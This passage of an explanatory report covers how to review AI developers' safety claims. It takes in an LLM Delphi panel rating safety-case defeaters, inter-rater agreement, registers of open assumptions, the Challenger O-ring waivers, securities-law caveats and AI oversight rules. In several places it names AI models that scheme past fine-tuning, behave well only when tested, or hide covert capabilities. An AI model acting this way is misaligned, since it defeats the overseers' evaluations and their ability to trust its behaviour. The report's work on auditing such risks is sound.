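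Pedigree scores have a similar weakness. Kloprogge and colleagues found that their results could depend on who was in the group and on details of the procedure. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) includes the method in its official guidance, but its *Strengths and limitations* warns that the person running the session can also affect the results, and that the method offers no clear way to handle extensive disagreement about the scores.

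The two experts who rated computer-generated defeaters for safety cases agreed moderately at best. Practitioners seem to expect this sort of result. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce a qualitative judgment to a single figure.

### A panel of language models

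In 2025 Barrett and colleagues tried to avoid the variation between human experts by replacing them with a language model. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. It ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Copies whose answers changed least from round to round counted for more in the final figure.

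The team first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. The panel was more likely to be wrong when the copies disagreed more, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

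The team then asked the panel for the probability that each of eight defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks was true. The panel rated seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the claims that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down (67%) and that attackers' own data could undermine the evaluation (73%). It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning. The team repeated the whole procedure ten times, and the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

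Barrett and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, and it means another team could repeat the exercise and get similar figures. But the 50 copies aren't independent raters. They had the same training and probably share the same blind spots, so if the model consistently overrates a certain kind of doubt, repeating the exercise won't correct it. The procedure also makes their answers converge, because each copy receives the others' estimates before revising its own.

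The forecasting test doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate either. Every Metaculus question had a known outcome, but nobody has established which of the eight defeaters are true. Good calibration also doesn't require much insight. If 65% of the doubts in safety cases are justified, a panel that always answered "65%" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which doubt to pursue. Seven estimates are within 11 points of each other, which is uncomfortably close to giving the same answer every time.

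The team suggests mixing language models with human experts, which would make a better test. Using models from several developers instead of copies of one model would also improve it.

### Measuring agreement before trusting a score

Reviewers can measure their agreement with little extra work, as long as they do it before discussing the document. At least two of them should list its assumptions separately and then compare lists. If one person finds 12 assumptions and the other finds 20, their totals will differ before either has rated anything.

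They should then rate a combined list, again separately. The share of ratings that match is a poor measure, because two people who call nearly everything "open" will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers sort 40 assumptions into open and answered. They agree that 24 are open and six are answered, and disagree about the other ten, so they agree on 75%. The first called 30 of the 40 open and the second called 28 open. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 60%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only (0.75 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.38.

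Weighted kappa is better for the ratings of dependence and answer because it treats a disagreement between levels 0 and 4 as worse than one between levels 0 and 1. The reviewers should calculate it separately for each scale, since they might agree about what the developer did but disagree about how much the assumption matters. In that case, clearer definitions of dependence would help more than further training in reading evidence. Four assumptions are far too few for these calculations. The reviewers would need several dozen, preferably from more than one company's documents.

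High agreement still wouldn't show that the ratings are right, since reviewers with the same background can make the same mistake. A practice document with known answers would help here too. It could include some doubts that it resolves and others that it only appears to resolve, to test whether reviewers can tell the difference.

If two reviewers still disagree after discussing an assumption, they should publish both ratings with their reasons. When one thinks the developer only mentioned the doubt about A2 (level 0) and the other thinks it ran a proper test (level 3), an average of 1.5 describes neither opinion. It is more useful to find out what the second reviewer counted as a test and the first did not, and the developer can often answer that.

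## Following open assumptions until they are closed

A developer can accept its score and still do nothing about the assumptions it left open. The reviewer should therefore ask the developer to keep a register of them. Each entry names the person responsible, the test that person will run, the date by which they must report, and an observation that would make the developer withdraw its conclusion. For the fictional risk report, the register might look like this:

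| Assumption | Owner | Test | Due | Observation that voids the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the tests drew out the model's full ability | Head of capability testing | An outside team tries for four weeks to beat the published scores | Before release | The team gets the model to do a dangerous task that the report says it cannot do |
| A2: the model behaves in use as it did in tests | Head of alignment testing | A check that catches 95% of models that behave well only in tests | Before release | The model fails the check |
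| A3: the test tasks resemble real ones | Head of threat modeling | Specialists compare the test tasks with real ones | Three months after release | A real task proves easier for the model than its test version |
| A4: users will not gain much better tools within the year | Head of product | Staff try the model with new public tools | Every month | A tool lets the model finish a dangerous task that it failed in testing |

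A1 and A2 are due before release because the release decision would change if either proved false. The developer has answered the doubt about A4 by limiting its claim to the tools available at release, but A4 stays in the register because that claim will go out of date.

The developer should fill in the last column before running the test, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterward. An observation can undermine the risk claim without proving the assumption false. Suppose the developer is 90% sure of A2, and the check gives a false alarm for 10% of models that behave well everywhere. If the model failed the check, the developer could be only about 49% sure of A2, and the yearly risk would be 0.49 × 0.001 + 0.51 × 0.05, or about 2.6%. The model might still be safe, but the developer could no longer claim a risk below 1 in 1,000.

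Anthropic has done some of this tracking. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which is an example of the doubt about A1. It thought the risk of a substantial shortfall was low and wrote that it was now tracking such gaps systematically, but it named no owner, deadline or result that would change its mind. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may be sensible, but a register should show when and why a developer has moved a deadline.

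Under the current policy, Anthropic must state in each risk report how its safeguards have changed since the previous report and which of its published safety goals it missed. The policy does not require Anthropic to report on assumptions that an earlier report left open.

### Six waivers before Challenger

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had been formally tracking damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to stop any hot gas that got past the first. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, traced how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found reasons to doubt the assumption that the second ring would work as a backup and kept flying the shuttle.

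Tests in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, which could leave the second O-ring loose. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, but admitted in the same entry that it did not know whether the second ring would seal once pressure reached about 40% of its maximum. NASA withdrew the classification in December 1982. Yet at a top-level review in February 1985, officials heard that O-ring damage was acceptable partly because of "redundancy".

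In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a recent flight and found that the first of its two sealing rings had never sealed. Gas had eroded that ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum their model predicted for a ring that sealed, and had started to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's written rule, a problem this serious constrained launches until staff had resolved it or had sufficient grounds "to conclude that this problem will not occur" on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six consecutive flights and then for *Challenger*'s final flight.

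Mulloy believed that a weak leak test had let putty hide a faulty seal, and that a test at twice the pressure would expose one. Nozzle rings still eroded on the October and November flights. Mulloy told the Commission that for each flight, reviewers considered whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". That standard is easier to meet than the written rule, which required them to consider whether the problem would happen again.

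The tracking also went wrong in other ways. Marshall recorded the constraint against the nozzle joint, but *Challenger*'s leak was in a field joint, a type that crews assembled at the launch site. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the shuttle program's managers, yet the Presidential Commission found that the program manager and the official above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. An entry in the problem report, dated five days before the launch, described the O-ring problem as closed. Mulloy and a colleague testified that such entries were mistakes.

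Thiokol also had evidence that cold was dangerous. In 1985 it tested how well a compressed O-ring followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. But Thiokol's engineers didn't propose a temperature limit until the evening before the launch, when they advised against flying below 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation that night while the engineers continued to object. If the constraint had included a minimum temperature since the summer, NASA could have checked the forecast against it instead of arguing the night before about whether it was too cold to launch.

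### Mistake or misconduct

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's internal records on the boosters and disagreed with the Commission, whose members had treated "waive" as a synonym for "ignore". In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that a launch constraint was a way to make sure an item got extra review, and didn't necessarily stop a flight. A waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place.

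The Commission emphasized managers' failure to pass on engineers' warnings. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had accepted the damage together, and that the engineers who opposed the last launch had written the earlier risk assessments. Each time they found damage, they analyzed it and judged it an acceptable risk, and the next successful flight made that decision a precedent. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance and concludes that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

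Vaughan's account of the waivers is convincing, but Marshall may still have broken another rule, because the Commission also identified a requirement to report constraints to the program's managers. The two accounts are easier to reconcile on who knew what. Vaughan writes that everyone knew about the recurring damage, while the Commission says that senior managers didn't know about the constraint. Vaughan also describes how thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, so senior managers could have known about the damage without learning how uncertain the analysis was.

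If the Commission is right, stricter reporting would have helped most. Vaughan's explanation is more troubling for anyone who relies on a register, because staff can fill in every entry correctly and still become used to the danger. A developer could become used to evaluation awareness in the same way if it accepted a higher level in each edition because the previous model had caused no disaster. To guard against this, each waiver should expire with the release it covers, and someone outside the team should approve any renewal. The team should also compare new results with its original prediction rather than with the last result it accepted.

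### When a warning is misleading

The U.S. Code's securities provision *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* generally protects a company from investors' lawsuits over a forecast if the company labels it as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements". These must identify important factors that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. The protection doesn't cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering.

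The law firm Simpson Thacher (2015) reports that a federal appeals court, in a case about the electronics company Harman, required warnings tailored to the particular forecast. Boilerplate doesn't meet that standard, and a blanket caveat wouldn't either. The court added that a warning cannot be meaningful if it is misleading given what has already happened, which would exclude even some quite specific caveats.

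Facebook's 2016 annual report warned that misuse of users' data could harm its business, although Facebook knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that shareholders had adequately alleged that these warnings were misleading, because they presented a risk that had already occurred as hypothetical. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not whether Facebook was liable. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in November 2024, as A&O Shearman's *United States Supreme Court Dismisses As Improvidently Granted A Putative Securities Class* (2024) reports, which left the ruling in place.

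WLF (2025), a legal group that supported Facebook, argues that risk warnings are about the future and that reasonable investors don't read them as statements about the past. One of the three appeals judges dissented on this point. Kocinski (2025), in *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures*, calls the court's approach an outlier among federal appeals courts.

A safety reviewer can use the test without settling the legal dispute. Wherever a report says that something "may" or "could" have happened or might happen in future, the reviewer can check whether it already has. The fictional developer wrote, "We cannot exclude that the model recognized some tests." If its own records showed that the model had recognized some, the sentence would be literally true but would make a known problem sound like a remote possibility.

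A rating such as "very low" is closer to an opinion than a forecast. In a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that an opinion in a securities filing can mislead if it implies an inquiry the company did not make or knowledge it did not have. But an opinion isn't misleading just because the company left out one fact that pointed the other way. Similarly, a reviewer should ask what investigation a reader would assume lay behind a rating, and whether the developer did that investigation.

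Securities law doesn't require a company to resolve the doubts it discloses about a forecast. The safe harbor can protect a company that describes a danger precisely and does nothing about it, and the statute adds no duty to update the forecast later.

### What AI rules ask developers to justify

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an answer. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which may pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). A developer that signs must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it releases a model. According to the law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, it must also be able to justify that decision to the EU's AI Office. The Code also calls for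 the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, much like the last column of the register.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also puts the burden of proof on developers that want to use weaker methods. Developers will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The American state laws focus on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to summarize their assessments when they release a model, but it doesn't require them to show that the risk is acceptable. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except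 reasonable statements made in good faith. An open assumption could therefore become a legal problem if it made the conclusion misleading, but a developer that sincerely and reasonably believed its risk rating would have a defense.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish reports on these models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. None of these duties requires a developer to defend its conclusion about risk.

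| Rule | What developers must publish | What they must justify | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk | Why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, in a report to the AI Office | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | No duty to show that the risk is acceptable | In force since January 2026 |
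| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, and reports on models | No duty to show that the risk is acceptable | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. According to the compliance website GPAI Safeguards, the grace period for enforcement ends on 2 August 2026.

### Who can demand an answer

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, run its own evaluation of a model and impose fines. An outside reviewer has none of these powers, but can send the Commission's AI Office a specific question about an open assumption.

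In the United States, state officials can enforce the disclosure rules. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) adds that a new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. If the center asks how companies justify their assumptions, those assumptions could receive closer review than the law's text suggests. But New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders may not learn when an incident contradicts a published assumption.

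Public questioning has achieved less. According to 張, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared before the New York City Council in October. None could say clearly how large the risk of catastrophic harm was, or promise to block a model's release automatically if it hadn't passed independent safety tests.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management, can require an outside review of all or part of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic added both powers to its policy on 29 April 2026. There is no clear public evidence that the trust has required a review, but it could have done so without outsiders knowing, because the policy allows the review to be private. METR's reviews don't show whether the trust has used this power, since Anthropic can also invite reviewers voluntarily, as it did in March, before the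 trust had the power.

Unless the trust requests it, the policy requires outside review only when Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The trust can decide on its own that the report omits such information, but not that a model crosses the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Anthropic can therefore leave it undecided whether a model has crossed the threshold, and doing so does not trigger a compulsory review.

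Reviewers under this procedure cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. That is more freedom than METR had when Anthropic could veto its reviews. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to answer the criticism, and the company's officers normally have the final say. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent.

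The trust could make a request more effective by keeping it narrow. For example, it could ask for a review of the August report's claim that strong covert capabilities are unlikely, and ask the reviewer to state what evidence would disprove it. Anthropic could then record the reviewer's answer in a register, with an owner and a date.
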